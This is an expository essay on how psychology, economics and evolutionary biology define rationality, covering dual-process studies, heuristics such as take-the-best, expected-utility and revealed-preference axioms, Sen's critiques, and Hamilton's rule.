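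Earlier work had already found that fast answers can be correct. In 2017 Bago and De Neys published four experiments, using tight deadlines and memory tasks, in which the right answer was often the first one people gave. Summarising that research, the British Psychological Society reports that about 30% of answers were right at once and about 10% were corrected after thinking. On those figures, roughly three out of four people who finished with the right answer had started with it. In *The Smart System 1*, Bago and De Neys (2019) reported seven studies of the bat-and-ball problem that led them to question the corrective view there as well. In *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking*, De Neys (2022) reviews research on logic, moral judgement and cooperation, and finds no solid ground for thinking that any type of answer is beyond intuition.

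Some dual-process theorists have responded by changing the model. In the newer version, which the 2025 overview *Metareasoning* describes, a problem can bring several competing intuitions to mind at once, some of them logical. Other critics doubt the framework itself. *Enriching Psychological Research by Exploring the Source and Nature of Noise* examines the whole spread of answers people gave in two well-known bat-and-ball experiments and concludes that unchecked intuition is too simple an explanation.

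Deliberation still matters, since most people who learned to answer quickly in Raoelison and De Neys's experiment had first worked the problem out slowly. They may also have found a short cut, such as subtracting and then halving the remainder (340 − 300 = 40, and half of 40 is 20), which easily fits into five seconds. The British Psychological Society notes that Bago and De Neys do not claim that fast thinking does logic in the same way as slow thinking.

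Training has a similar effect. In *Debiasing System 1*, Boissin, Caparos and colleagues (2022) gave people problems about base rates. In one, a study contains 996 businessmen and four firemen, and people must say whether Person K, who was chosen at random and is brave, is more likely to be a businessman or a fireman. Even if firemen were ten times as likely as businessmen to be brave, the odds would be 996 to 40 in favour of a businessman. In the first study, 50 participants received a short explanation after each of three practice problems, while 51 did the same problems without explanations. After the training, most of the trained group got new problems of this type right on their first hunch. Training also worked for conjunction problems, and the effect lasted at least two months.

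School seems to do this more gradually. Petrova (2026), in *How cognitive ability and logical intuition evolve during middle and high school*, describes a French study by Laura Charbit and colleagues, who gave over 300 pupils base-rate problems with a three-second limit for the first answer. Pupils of about 17 gave better first answers than pupils of about 12, and only the older group improved when they had time to reconsider. In Stanovich's terms, extra time is little use to someone who hasn't yet learned the rule well enough to apply it. The 17-year-olds who scored high on a test of cognitive ability tended to correct a wrong first answer, whereas adults who score high tend to get the first answer right.

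If PP-rationality requires appropriate reasoning at the moment of answering, then a person who says "5 cents" on the fiftieth problem is less rational than she was when she worked it out on the third, which seems backwards. More plausibly, her quick answer is rational because it displays a skill she acquired by reasoning, as a chess master's move does. The five people who were right from their first hunch are harder to classify, since the experiment does not show where their skill came from. Seventeen of the 62 participants had also seen the original problem before and could give its answer. People seem reluctant to give quick thinkers credit. Dolan (2025), in *Humans and AI both rate deliberate thinkers as smarter than intuitive ones*, reports that they judge slow thinkers to be more intelligent and reliable even when fast thinkers are just as accurate.

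### Errors by what standard?

Nobody disputes that 10 cents is the wrong answer, because anyone can check it by adding up the prices. Other problems in the heuristics-and-biases tradition are less straightforward. In one, a cab has been in a hit-and-run accident at night. In the city, 85% of cabs are Green and 15% are Blue. A witness says that the cab was Blue, and a court has found that he identifies colours correctly 80% of the time under such conditions.

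Most people put the probability that the cab was Blue at about 80%. Kahneman and Tversky's answer is 41%. Out of every 100 cabs, 15 are Blue. The witness would correctly identify 12 of them, but he would also mistake 17 of the 85 Green cabs for Blue. So he would be right 12 of the 29 times he said "Blue", or about 41%.

Kahneman and Tversky judged such answers by the standards of logic, probability theory and the economists' theory of expected utility. In *Rationality wars*, Hortal (2025) notes that they called departures from these standards "violations", "failures" and "errors of judgement", among other terms. They rarely if ever called people irrational. According to Hortal, that conclusion came mostly from their readers, including their critics.

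Some critics argue that the experimenters made some of the mistakes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*, one objection is that nobody can calculate the answer to the cab problem without a theory of how witnesses behave. The court tested this witness with equal numbers of Blue and Green cabs. If he is less ready to say "Blue" on a street where most cabs are Green, he will mistake fewer than 17 Green cabs for Blue ones, and 41% is too low.

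Others accept the standard but think people understood a different question. When Klaus Fiedler asked which statement about Linda was more frequent instead of which was more probable, the share of people who committed the fallacy fell from 77% to 27%. Ralph Hertwig and Gerd Gigerenzer found that most people do not seem to take "probable" in its mathematical sense here. If they take it to mean something like "plausible", then preferring the feminist bank teller isn't a mistake. This cannot be the whole explanation, because Gould understood the question and still felt inclined to choose the feminist bank teller.

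The conditions of the experiment also affect people's errors. In another of Kahneman and Tversky's problems, people who had to decide whether a man was a lawyer or an engineer paid little attention to how many of each there were in the group. When Gigerenzer and two colleagues had people draw the descriptions blindly from an urn, so that they could see the choice was random, the neglect disappeared. Bhui, Dorst and colleagues, in *The roots of rationality*, suggest that such differences explain much of the disagreement over human rationality. Errors are larger when people read about a one-off problem and smaller when they can practise and get feedback. The feedback may be essential, since most of Raoelison and De Neys's participants did not improve after 50 rounds of practice without it.

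Gigerenzer's deeper disagreement is that logic and probability are the wrong standard for many real decisions, and that a way of deciding should be judged by whether it works. Bhui and colleagues contrast coherence with correspondence, which is agreement with the facts. Tim, who believed that he was Superman, had coherent beliefs that did not match the facts. Pothos and Pleskac note a lack of evidence that the incoherence people show harms them.

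The case for coherence is strongest when no outside fact can settle which decision is right. Tversky and Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes to fight a disease that threatened 600 lives. One would save 200 people for certain. The other had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72% chose the certain option. A second group read about the same programmes in terms of deaths: 400 people would die for certain, or there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that 600 would. In that group, 78% chose the gamble. Both choices are defensible, and each programme saves 200 lives on average. But it is an error if the choice depends on whether the description mentions survivors or deaths, and only a test of consistency can reveal that error.

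Kahneman later came to doubt the standard he had used. Hortal quotes his view that it is too demanding, since complete coherence is "psychologically unrealizable", and also too permissive, since it ignores things like regret. Kahneman and Tversky had earlier maintained that their dispute with Gigerenzer was only about words. Hortal disagrees and argues that the two sides have different aims and that neither can define rationality for the other.

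### Limited minds and simple rules

Both sides trace their ideas to Herbert Simon, who introduced the term "bounded rationality" in the 1950s. Simon objected that the perfectly rational agent of economic theory has complete information and an unlimited ability to calculate, which no organism has. A perfect chess player would have to examine more positions than the universe has molecules, and everyday problems may be no easier. Simon suggested that people "satisfice": they decide what would be good enough and take the first option that meets that standard. A woman selling her house, for example, might accept the first offer above £300,000. She doesn't need to know what every buyer in the country would pay or estimate the value of waiting another month.

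Simon first thought of satisficing as a fallback for people who "have not the wits to maximize". But he also held that behaviour makes sense only in relation to its surroundings. Hortal retells his example of an ant that follows a winding path over a beach. The path looks complicated because the beach is uneven, and the ant may be following a simple rule. Kahneman and Tversky took up the idea of limited minds and looked for the errors that such minds make. Gigerenzer, the psychologist Peter Todd and others took up the idea that behaviour must be understood in relation to its surroundings. They call a decision rule ecologically rational when it succeeds in the environment where people use it.

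Their best-known example is take-the-best, a rule that Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein proposed in 1996. Suppose you have to say which of two cities is larger, and you know a few facts about each that you can use as clues. A clue's validity is how often it gives the right answer when it distinguishes two cities. If the city with a top football club is the larger one in 85 out of 100 pairs where only one city has such a club, that clue has a validity of 85%. The table shows two imaginary cities, with the clues in order of validity.

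| Clue | Validity | Northport | Southfield |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| National capital | 95% | No | No |
| Top football club | 85% | Yes | No |
| University | 65% | No | Yes |
| Trade fair | 60% | No | Yes |

Take-the-best has three rules. The search rule is to start with the most valid clue. The stopping rule is to stop at the first clue on which the cities differ. The decision rule is to choose the city that clue favours, or to toss a coin if no clue separates them. Neither city is the capital, so you move on to football, find that only Northport has a top club, and answer "Northport" without looking at the university or the trade fair. If you had counted the clues in favour of each city, a method called tallying, you would have chosen Southfield by two to one.

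Whether it is wise to stop there depends on the validity of each clue. Suppose the clues are independent, so their odds can be multiplied. The football club favours Northport by 85 to 15, or about 5.7 to 1. The university favours Southfield by 65 to 35 and the trade fair by 60 to 40, or together about 2.8 to 1. Northport is still the better answer by about two to one, so looking at the remaining clues would not have changed the answer. But if the football clue had a validity of only 70%, its odds would be about 2.3 to 1, and the two weaker clues together would outweigh it. Take-the-best does well when one clue is much better than the rest, and tallying when the clues are about equally good.

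In 1999 Jean Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein compared take-the-best with other methods on many sets of real data. It needed fewer than three clues on average. On new cases, it did better than linear regression, the standard statistical technique for weighing many clues together, particularly when there were few examples to learn from. This is because regression adjusts every weight to fit the available examples. With only a dozen cities, some of those weights reflect accidents, such as a small town that happens to have a trade fair, and make predictions about new cities less accurate. Leaving information out causes other errors, but it makes a method less likely to fit such accidents.

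These results are less decisive than they look. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Nick Chater, Mike Oaksford and colleagues found that standard machine-learning methods, which the 1999 contest had left out, performed just as well. Also, most of the evidence comes from computer simulations, which show how well the rule would work if people used it but not whether they do. And the rule is simple only for someone who already knows which clues are best. Learning how valid each clue is and ranking them may take a lot of work, which the count of "fewer than three clues" doesn't include.

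The success of take-the-best does not make coherence unnecessary either. Gigerenzer and Goldstein wrote that thinking has to meet "more important constraints than internal consistency", but using their rule requires ranking clues by validity. To do that, one has to accept that if football is a better clue than universities, and universities are better than trade fairs, then football is better than trade fairs.

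### Judging by results

Ecological rationality includes step-by-step models of how people decide, so Zilhão associates it with the psychological notion of rationality in *Cognition and Rationality*, which sorts the schools of thought using Kacelnik's labels. But under ecological rationality, whether a decision counts as rational depends on its results. One rule that Gigerenzer's group studies is to catch a ball by running so that the angle of your gaze stays constant. Baseball players follow this rule without thinking about it, and some animals seem to intercept their prey the same way. The pilots who landed an airliner in the Hudson River in 2009 used it deliberately to work out that they could not reach a runway. PP-rationality might apply to the pilots and not to a hunting animal, but Gigerenzer considers the rule rational in both cases because it works.

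The psychologist John Anderson's method, rational analysis, concentrates even more on results. The researcher specifies a person's or animal's goals, its environment and the limits on its computing power, then calculates the best possible behaviour under those conditions and compares it with what the creature does. Zilhão quotes Anderson's remark that the aim is to prescribe the behaviour of a system "rather than how to compute it". For example, if some memories are much more likely to be useful than others, a good memory system will keep those within easy reach and let the others fade, so forgetting need not be a defect.

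Rational analysis can also change whether a choice counts as an error. In 1968 Peter Wason showed people a set of cards and a rule about them, such as "if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other". The cards showed, say, A, K, 4 and 7, and people had to choose which to turn over to test the rule. Logically, they should turn the A and the 7, because only a vowel paired with an odd number can refute the rule. Most choose the A and the 4, or the A alone. Oaksford and Chater showed in 1994 that these choices make sense if people are trying to reduce their uncertainty as much as possible.

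Suppose a doctor suspects that everyone who eats a certain rare mushroom falls ill. In a town of 1,000 people, ten have eaten it, and 5% of people are ill at any time for other reasons. Asking healthy people whether they ate the mushroom is like turning over the 7, since one healthy eater would refute the idea. But even if the mushroom is harmless, only about one healthy person in 100 will have eaten it, so a check will nearly always fail to find one. Asking ill people is like turning over the 4. About one ill person in 100 will have eaten the mushroom if it is harmless, and about one in six (10 out of roughly 60) if the doctor is right. When a cause is rare, checking ill people is therefore a good way of learning about the world, even though it is the wrong choice by the rules of logic.

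This reinterpretation is persuasive, but it depends on the researcher's assumption that people treat the cards like a rare mushroom. When behaviour doesn't match the calculated optimum, a researcher can always assume a different goal or environment. Bhui and colleagues acknowledge the worry that, without clear constraints, almost anything could turn out to be optimal. Biologists have the same difficulty when a starling's feeding does not fit the currency they first tried.

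*Mind, rationality, and cognition* (Chater, Felin and colleagues, 2017) is a debate among a dozen scholars, in which Chater and Oaksford compare rational analysis with explaining the heart by its function of pumping blood. Both explanations judge a system by an external standard, whereas economists who explain choices by preferences look only for balance among a person's own beliefs, preferences and actions. Chater and Oaksford add that a system can count as functionally optimal if no small change would improve it. The lens of the human eye is optimal in this sense, even though a designer starting afresh might have chosen a different kind of eye.

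Psychologists who judge by results usually count correct answers about cities, catches, or success at whatever other goal they attribute to the person, whereas a biologist would measure fitness. Their verdicts also depend on the environment. The juror who believed that a defendant was guilty because he looked suspicious could be using an ecologically rational rule if she lived in a town where guilty people looked shifty more often than innocent ones and jurors had little else to go on. The same rule would not be ecologically rational in a town where looks were unrelated to guilt. A philosopher would ask what reason she had to think that she lived in the first town.

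## Economics: consistent choice

Berg and Gigerenzer (2006) observe in *Peacemaking among inconsistent rationalities?* that economic theory offers almost no way to judge whether a single choice is rational, because its standard applies to pairs of choices. An economist therefore could not assess a single verdict by the juror who judged by looks. Whether two choices contradict each other depends on a short list of conditions on preference, which economists call axioms.

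### Putting numbers on preferences

A person's preferences are complete if, for any two options, she either prefers one or is indifferent between them. They are transitive if, whenever she considers A at least as good as B and B at least as good as C, she also considers A at least as good as C. If the number of options is finite, a utility function can represent any complete and transitive preferences by assigning higher numbers to the options she prefers.

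One way to build the function is to score each option by counting the options it is at least as good as, including itself. If she prefers cherries to pears and pears to apples, cherries score 3, pears 2 and apples 1. Transitivity ensures that the scores match her preferences, because the count for cherries includes every fruit in the count for pears, as well as cherries themselves. If she instead preferred apples to cherries, her preferences would form a circle and each fruit would score 2, wrongly representing her as indifferent between them.

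Only the order of these numbers matters, so 300, 2 and 1 would do as well as 3, 2 and 1. Jeremy Bentham, the founder of utilitarianism, had thought of utility as a physical quantity of pleasure and pain. According to Blume and Easley's *Rationality* (2007), economists did not generally accept until the 1930s that they needed only the order.

Ranking outcomes is not enough to settle choices between gambles. Someone who ranks a holiday above a dinner, and a dinner above nothing, might or might not give up a guaranteed dinner for an even chance of the holiday, depending on how much better she thinks the holiday is. In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that if preferences meet two more conditions, continuity and independence, outcomes can be assigned numbers that reflect how much better she thinks one is than another.

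Continuity means that if she ranks P above Q and Q above R, some gamble between P and R is exactly as good to her as Q. Suppose she is indifferent between a guaranteed dinner and a 30% chance of the holiday, with nothing otherwise. If the holiday has a utility of 1 and getting nothing has a utility of 0, the dinner has a utility of 0.3.

Independence means that if P is at least as good as Q, then a gamble that gives her P with some probability, and R otherwise, is at least as good as one that gives her Q with the same probability, and R otherwise. R is equally likely in both gambles, so it should make no difference. Suppose she can choose between a 50% chance of the dinner and a 20% chance of the holiday. She values a dinner as much as a 30% chance of the holiday, so by independence a 50% chance of the dinner is as good as a 50% chance of a 30% chance of the holiday, or 15%. She should therefore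 choose the 20% chance of the holiday.

In general, her preferences rank gambles by their expected utility, the sum of each outcome's utility multiplied by its probability:

V(P) = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ)

Anyone whose preferences meet all four conditions behaves as if she maximised this sum. She does not have to calculate it or know that it exists.

The four conditions are not equally convincing as standards of rationality. Someone may violate completeness without being irrational, for example by being unable to rank a career in law against one in music. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls completeness more a mathematical convenience than a principle of rationality. Continuity implies that a person who prefers $2 to $1, and $1 to death, would accept some tiny risk of death to get $2 instead of $1. People do take such risks when they cross a busy road to save a dollar, though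 the implication sounds absurd.

Independence is the condition that people most famously violate. Many people prefer a certain $3,000 to an 80% chance of $4,000, but prefer a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000. Each option in the second pair is equivalent to a 25% chance of getting the corresponding option in the first pair and a 75% chance of getting nothing. If $0 has a utility of 0, the first preference implies that u(3,000) is greater than 0.8 × u(4,000), and the second implies that it is smaller. The French economist Maurice Allais published examples of this kind in 1953, and several later theories, including Kahneman and Tversky's prospect theory, drop independence to describe such choices.

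### Adding an option to the menu

Independence of irrelevant alternatives means that a person's preference between two options does not depend on which other options are available. Someone can violate it without any gambling, for instance by ordering fish when the choice is fish or steak, but steak when there is also chicken. Despite the similar name, it is different from the independence condition in the expected-utility theorem, which is about mixing gambles with the same third prospect. Someone can violate that condition while choosing between only two options at a time, as in Allais's examples.

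Because choosers vary, experimenters often see only the share of choices that go to each option. They then test regularity, the condition that adding an option never raises the share of an option already there. Suppose a shop sells a basic camera and a better, more expensive one, and half its customers buy each. To test whether an inferior option changes the choice between these two, the shop adds a decoy that costs more than the better camera and is no better. If 60% of customers now buy the better camera, the shares violate regularity. This cannot happen if every customer has a fixed ranking of cameras and picks the highest one on sale, because a new camera could only take customers away from the old ones.

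Regularity is a weaker condition than requiring the ratio between two options' shares to stay the same. Suppose the shop instead adds a near-copy of the better camera, and 25% of customers then buy each of these two while 50% still buy the basic camera. Neither original camera has gained customers, so regularity holds. But the ratio has changed, because the basic camera used to sell as well as the better one and now sells twice as well.

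### Two bags of fruit

Nobody can see preferences directly, so in 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed inferring them from purchases. If someone buys one bundle of goods when she could have afforded another, she reveals that she finds the first at least as good.

Suppose a woman has $8 to spend. Oranges cost $2 each and apples $1, and she buys three oranges and two apples. On another day the prices are swapped, and she spends another $8 on two oranges and three apples.

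| | Three oranges, two apples | Two oranges, three apples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Oranges $2, apples $1 | $8 (bought) | $7 |
| Oranges $1, apples $2 | $7 | $8 (bought) |

On the first day she could have bought the second bundle for $7 and spent the remaining dollar on a fourth apple. She turned that down, so she must like the first bundle at least as much as two oranges and four apples, and therefore more than the second bundle. On the second day she could have bought the first bundle and an extra orange, so by the same reasoning she likes the second bundle more than the first, and no utility function can rank each bundle above the other.

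The argument depends on her preferring more fruit to less. Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024), in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*, point out that a utility function giving every bundle the same number would fit any purchases. Someone who did not care what she ate could buy anything without contradicting herself.

The generalised axiom of revealed preference, or GARP, extends the test to longer chains of choices. Bundle A is revealed preferred to bundle B if B cost no more than A when the person bought A, and strictly revealed preferred if B cost less. GARP rules out any chain in which A is revealed preferred to B, B to C, and so on, to a last bundle that is strictly revealed preferred to A.

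Every buyer who maximises a utility function that rises with more of each good satisfies GARP. In 1967 Sydney Afriat proved the converse, that any finite record of purchases which satisfies GARP fits some such function. He did this by finding a utility u for each bundle and a positive number λ for each purchase, roughly the value of an extra dollar at the time. For any two purchases s and t, these have to satisfy

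uₛ ≤ uₜ + λₜ × (cost of bundle s at t's prices − cost of bundle t at t's prices)

If A and B are the fruit buyer's two bundles, the formula requires that u(B) ≤ u(A) − λ(A), because B cost a dollar less than A when she bought A. It also requires that u(A) ≤ u(B) − λ(B). Adding the two inequalities gives 0 ≤ −λ(A) − λ(B), which is impossible when both λs are positive.

A record of choices can also pass because the options left little or no room for inconsistency. Berg and Gigerenzer note that someone who chooses from the menu {a, b, c} and then from {c, d, e} cannot be inconsistent, since the menus share only one option. Likewise, if the fruit buyer's budget had changed but the prices had not, she could not have violated GARP, provided she spent all her money each time.

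### Measuring inconsistency

The fruit buyer's mistake is fairly small, since only a dollar separates the bundles, and Afriat's efficiency index measures its size. The index uses a fraction e, and a purchase reveals a preference only over bundles that cost at most e times the $8 she spent. If e is 0.9, the limit is $7.20, so the $7 bundles still count and the contradiction remains. If e is 0.85, the limit is $6.80, so they no longer count and the contradiction disappears. The cutoff is where the limit equals $7, so her index is 7/8, or 0.875.

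Polisson and Quah (2024), in *Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability, and Afriat's Efficiency Index*, explain such a score in terms of wasted money. Whatever her utility function, as long as she prefers more fruit to less, she could have been just as satisfied spending about an eighth less on at least one of her purchases. But for at least one such function, she wasted no more than about an eighth on either day. Because the index uses the same fraction for every purchase, one bad lapse can determine the score of someone who is otherwise consistent.

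People rarely score a perfect 1. *Ever since Ellsberg* (Dembo, Kariv and colleagues, 2026) analyses an experiment in which 154 people repeatedly divided a budget among three assets at varying prices. Each asset paid out in a different event, and people knew that one of the three events had a probability of one-third, but not how the remaining two-thirds was split between the other two. Only 20 people (13%) made choices perfectly consistent with maximising some utility function. But more than two-thirds scored above 0.9, even when their choices also had to make sense given the odds they had been told. That share fell to 29% when their choices had to fit maximising expected utility with all three events treated as equally likely.

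Part of this gap comes from people who dislike unknown odds. Suppose someone would rather bet on the event with the known probability of one-third than on either of the others. If she is acting on probabilities, she must think that each of the other events has a chance of less than one-third, which is impossible because together they have a chance of two-thirds. Daniel Ellsberg described choices like this in 1961 as an objection to Leonard Savage's theory that a rational person acts as if she had assigned a probability to every event. The bettor's choices can still satisfy GARP, because some utility functions give less value to payments that depend on unknown odds. She is then E-rational in the basic sense, although she does not maximise expected utility.

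### Why economists leave out the process

Consistency is an appealing standard largely because anyone can check a record of purchases. Samuelson wanted a theory of the consumer "freed from any vestigial traces of the utility concept". Another economist, Fritz Machlup, argued in 1946 that people's accounts of their motives in interviews are unreliable or incomplete, and psychologists later found evidence for this. Kacelnik made a similar complaint about PP-rationality.

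Defining rationality as consistency also keeps the economist's own tastes out of the judgement. Critics often say that the theory portrays people as selfish, but Blume and Easley reply that consistency doesn't determine what people prefer. The same theory can describe an altruist or a racist. It doesn't require complete information, or even accurate beliefs. Economists use the term "rational expectations" for the assumption that everyone's beliefs are correct, which Blume and Easley consider a misuse of "rational".

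Some of the choosers that economists study, such as firms, have no mind. Dozens of managers may have a part in a furniture firm's decisions to buy timber and hire carpenters, but an economist doesn't need to know what each of them thought to ask whether the firm could have made the same number of chairs for less money. Afriat applied the idea of cost inefficiency to producers before he applied it to consumers. The test also works on animals, since it doesn't require knowing what they think. Katzen, Chung and colleagues (2023), who used GARP on a worm in *The nematode worm C. elegans chooses between bacterial foods*, stress that passing it neither requires reasoning nor shows that any took place.

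But an economist cannot predict a shopper's next purchase from a record of consistent purchases alone. He also has to assume that the earlier purchases came from something stable in her, such as a lasting preference. Blume and Easley say that most economists do assume this, whatever they say about method. These economists explain that an investor bought shares because she believed the price would rise and wanted to be richer, and they treat the belief and the desire as real states of mind.

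### The money pump

The money-pump argument is the best-known case for transitivity. Suppose a man with a bag of apples prefers cherries to pears, pears to apples, and apples to cherries. A dealer offers him pears for his apples plus 10 cents, and he accepts because he prefers pears. He then pays 10 cents to swap the pears for cherries, and another 10 cents to swap the cherries for apples. He has his apples again but is 30 cents poorer, and the dealer can repeat the trades.

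This is an argument from results. Like the argument that incoherent forecasters are bound to incur higher penalties, it gives someone who doesn't care about consistency a reason to be consistent.

The main reply is that the man can plan ahead by working backwards from the last trade. Suppose he knows that the dealer plans three trades and will leave if he refuses one. If he ever holds cherries, he will pay to exchange them for apples, so accepting the second trade means ending up with apples. Refusing it means keeping the pears, which he prefers to apples. He will therefore accept the first trade and refuse the second, paying 10 cents for fruit he likes better. His preferences are still circular, but the dealer cannot exploit them.

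Defenders of the argument have responded with more elaborate schemes, in which the dealer keeps coming back after a refusal. But the more persistent and well informed the dealer has to be, the less the argument applies to ordinary shoppers, who seldom meet such a dealer.

Blume and Easley object instead to how economists use the money pump argument. Many undergraduate textbooks present it just before they assume that consumers have transitive preferences. At best the argument shows how people ought to choose, but the textbooks need evidence that people do choose that way. Blume and Easley are more comfortable with the claim that traders with incoherent beliefs lose money and drop out of financial markets, because researchers can test it against market data.

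Some apparent violations of transitivity are also just changes of mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that the axioms concern a person's preferences at a single time, but experimenters usually collect choices one after another. Someone who picks pears over apples this morning and apples over pears tonight may never have held contradictory preferences.

### Redescribing the options

Because people change their minds, economists can excuse almost any inconsistency. Suppose someone picks an apple over an orange on Monday and an orange over an apple on Tuesday. Berg and Gigerenzer point out that the contradiction vanishes if "an apple on Monday" and "an apple on Tuesday" are different goods, since the person has then never faced the same choice twice. If every option is dated this way, no choices are inconsistent, including those of the fruit buyer with a score of 7/8.

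Sometimes redescription is clearly right. The economist Amartya Sen gives the example of a guest who can take the last apple from a fruit basket or take nothing. She takes nothing. If the basket had held two apples, she would have taken one. Her preference between an apple and nothing therefore depends on whether there is a second apple, which violates independence of irrelevant alternatives. But she is following a rule of good manners, and taking the last apple is a different act from taking an apple and leaving one.

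In another of Sen's examples, an acquaintance invites a man to tea, and he would like to go. If the invitation is to tea or cocaine, he stays at home, because he has learned something about his host. His choices are consistent, since he prefers tea in a house without cocaine to staying at home, and staying at home to tea in a house with it.

Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, concludes that the idea of purely internal consistency is "essentially confused", because nobody can tell whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the chooser's aims, values or norms.

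Bossert and Suzumura (2008), in *External Norms and Rationality of Choice*, accept this point but try to keep the theory by adding a list of the choices that a norm forbids, such as taking an apple when it is the only one. A person's choice then has to be at least as good as every option except the forbidden ones. When the guest leaves the last apple, she reveals nothing about how much she likes apples, and her choices fit an ordinary preference.

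The repair is general, but it has the same weakness as putting dates on apples, because any behaviour would count as consistent if we could say that a norm forbade everything the person did not choose. Bossert and Suzumura put almost no limits on what the norms can be, though they don't suggest that every set of norms is desirable.

The story about manners is persuasive because we can test it. If the guest left the last apple out of politeness, she should eat it when she is alone. If the man stayed at home because of what he learned from the menu, he should also stay at home when the invitation is only to tea but a friend mentions the cocaine. A redescription that makes predictions like these adds to what we know about the person, whereas one invented for a single pair of choices only hides the contradiction. Either way, Sen seems right that the choices alone don't settle which description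 to use.

### What goes into utility

Sen had made a broader complaint in *Rational Fools* (1977). If utility is whatever a person's choices maximise, then everyone who chooses consistently pursues her own utility, including a martyr. Sen called this "definitional egoism", because it makes people egoists by definition, whatever their motives.

Amartya Sen tells a story about two boys who find a large apple and a small one. The first boy tells the second to choose, and the second takes the large one. When the first complains that this is unfair, the second asks which apple he would have picked. The first says the small one, and the second replies that he has nothing to complain about, since he got the small one. If a boy's choices reveal what is good for him, the second boy is right. But the first would have picked the small apple out of good manners, not because he wanted it.

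Economists use one ranking to describe what a person chooses, what is in her interest, and what she thinks ought to happen. *Sen on Economic Rationality* (Philosophy Etc, 2006) quotes Sen as saying that a person with no use for these distinctions "must be a bit of a fool". Economists also use these rankings to say which policies make people better off, and the boy's complaint shows why that is risky. This weakens a possible reply to Sen, that economists use utility only to describe choices.

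Other economists have made the wider notion of utility work for them. In the 1980s Gary Becker and Robert Barro proposed a "dynastic" utility, in which a parent's utility includes that of her children, which in turn includes that of theirs:

parent's utility = utility of own consumption + (weight per child × number of children × utility of each child)

A mother who breastfeeds uses her own energy to feed her baby, which would be a loss if her utility depended only on her own consumption. Suppose breastfeeding takes 2 units of utility from her and gives her baby 5, and she values each unit of the baby's utility at 0.5 units of her own. She gains 2.5 and loses 2, so feeding the baby maximises her utility.

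Dynastic utility explains lactation only as well as it explains the weight a mother puts on her children's utility. An economist who infers that weight from how much mothers nurse could fit any amount of nursing, including none. Biologists, by contrast, explain lactation by relatedness, which gives them a weight in advance. Dynastic utility is easier to test if the weight that fits a mother's nursing must also fit her other decisions, such as how much she spends on her children's schooling.

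### Simon and the cost of working it out

Economics does have a notion of good reasoning, procedural rationality, which Simon contrasted with substantive rationality in 1976. His paper also explained that economists had managed without this notion because they could work out the best choice from the goal and the circumstances, without knowing any psychology.

Working out the best choice is a good way to predict behaviour only if the chooser can work it out too. A driver who wants the shortest route to ten addresses and back to the depot has 10!/2, or about 1.8 million, routes to choose from. With 20 addresses there are more than a billion billion. A driver with a map cannot compare them all, so she might always go to the nearest address she hasn't visited, or deal with one district at a time. Both methods are sensible, but they can produce different routes. To predict hers, an economist has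 to know which method she uses. Simon thought this would require a different style of research, with less deduction from axioms and more observation of how people solve problems.

Even consistency can require an impossible amount of calculation. The Stanford Encyclopedia quotes Savage's worry about a person who has to bet on a remote digit of π. The digit follows from things she already knows, so his theory requires her to compute it, even if that costs more than she could win. Savage wondered whether the theory could allow for the cost of thinking, but suspected that this would lead to a paradox. His suspicion makes sense, because deciding how much thought a problem deserves also takes thought.

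A shortcut that saves time can be reasonable even if it leads to inconsistent choices. Berg and Gigerenzer adapt an example from the economist Ariel Rubinstein about a shopper with a long catalogue and little time. She prefers item a to b, and b to c, but she looks only at the first and last items and takes the better one. If the catalogue begins with c and ends with b, she chooses b, although a is in the middle. If it begins with a and ends with c, she chooses a, although b is in the middle. Her two choices contradict each other, but she may be as well off as if she had read every page, given the time she saves.

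An economist can redescribe this too, by counting the time spent reading about each item along with its price. This redescription is testable, because if it is right, the shopper will give up the rule when the catalogue has only four pages. But it relies on how she searched, which the theory of consistent choice was supposed to leave out.

In 2007, Blume and Easley thought that the models produced by Simon's followers worked only for small classes of problems. They argue that economists should judge a theory of choice by how well it explains markets, not by how well it predicts one person's choices. That is a reasonable defence of assuming consistency when studying a market with thousands of buyers, but it gives no reason to think that the shopper with the catalogue made a mistake.

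## Evolutionary biology: maximising fitness

Economists infer what a shopper is maximising from what she buys, but biologists specify the quantity, fitness, before they look at the behaviour, because they have a theory of how the behaviour arose. Animals inherit their genes from ancestors that reproduced, so genes that helped those ancestors feed, fight or raise young are common today.

The process works on alleles, the alternative versions of a gene. Suppose ten of every hundred birds carry an allele that makes them slightly better at finding insects and, for simplicity, that each chick inherits its version from one parent. Carriers leave 2.2 surviving offspring on average, and other birds leave 2.0. The ten carriers produce 22 offspring and the other ninety produce 180, so the carriers' share rises from 10% to 10.9% in one generation. If the advantage lasts, carriers will make up half the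 population after about 23 generations.

Whether an allele spreads depends on its carriers' relative fitness, which is their reproductive success divided by the population average. Here it is 2.2/2.02, or about 1.09. If the other birds had left 2.5 offspring each, the allele would have become rarer, even though its carriers still left 2.2.

### Counting relatives

An allele can also spread through the relatives of the animal that carries it, since they are likely to carry copies. The British biologist William Hamilton worked out the condition in 1964. An allele that makes an animal help a relative will spread if

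rB > C

C is the number of offspring the helper gives up, B is the number of extra offspring the relative has as a result, and r is their relatedness, which is 1/2 for full siblings and 1/8 for cousins. If a bird gives up one chick so that its sister can raise three more, rB is 1.5, which is greater than C, and the allele spreads. If the bird makes the same sacrifice for a cousin, rB is only 0.375, and the allele dies out. The cousin would have to raise more than eight extra chicks for the allele to spread.

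Strictly, r measures how much more likely the relative is than a random member of the population to carry the allele. If r were just the probability that the recipient carries the allele, Hamilton's rule would favour helping strangers whenever the allele was already common.

Inclusive fitness adds up these effects. The bird that helped its sister lost one chick and gained the equivalent of 1.5, so helping raised its inclusive fitness by 0.5. Inclusive fitness counts only the effects that the bird causes. If the sister had raised three more chicks because of a warm spring, the bird's inclusive fitness would be no higher.

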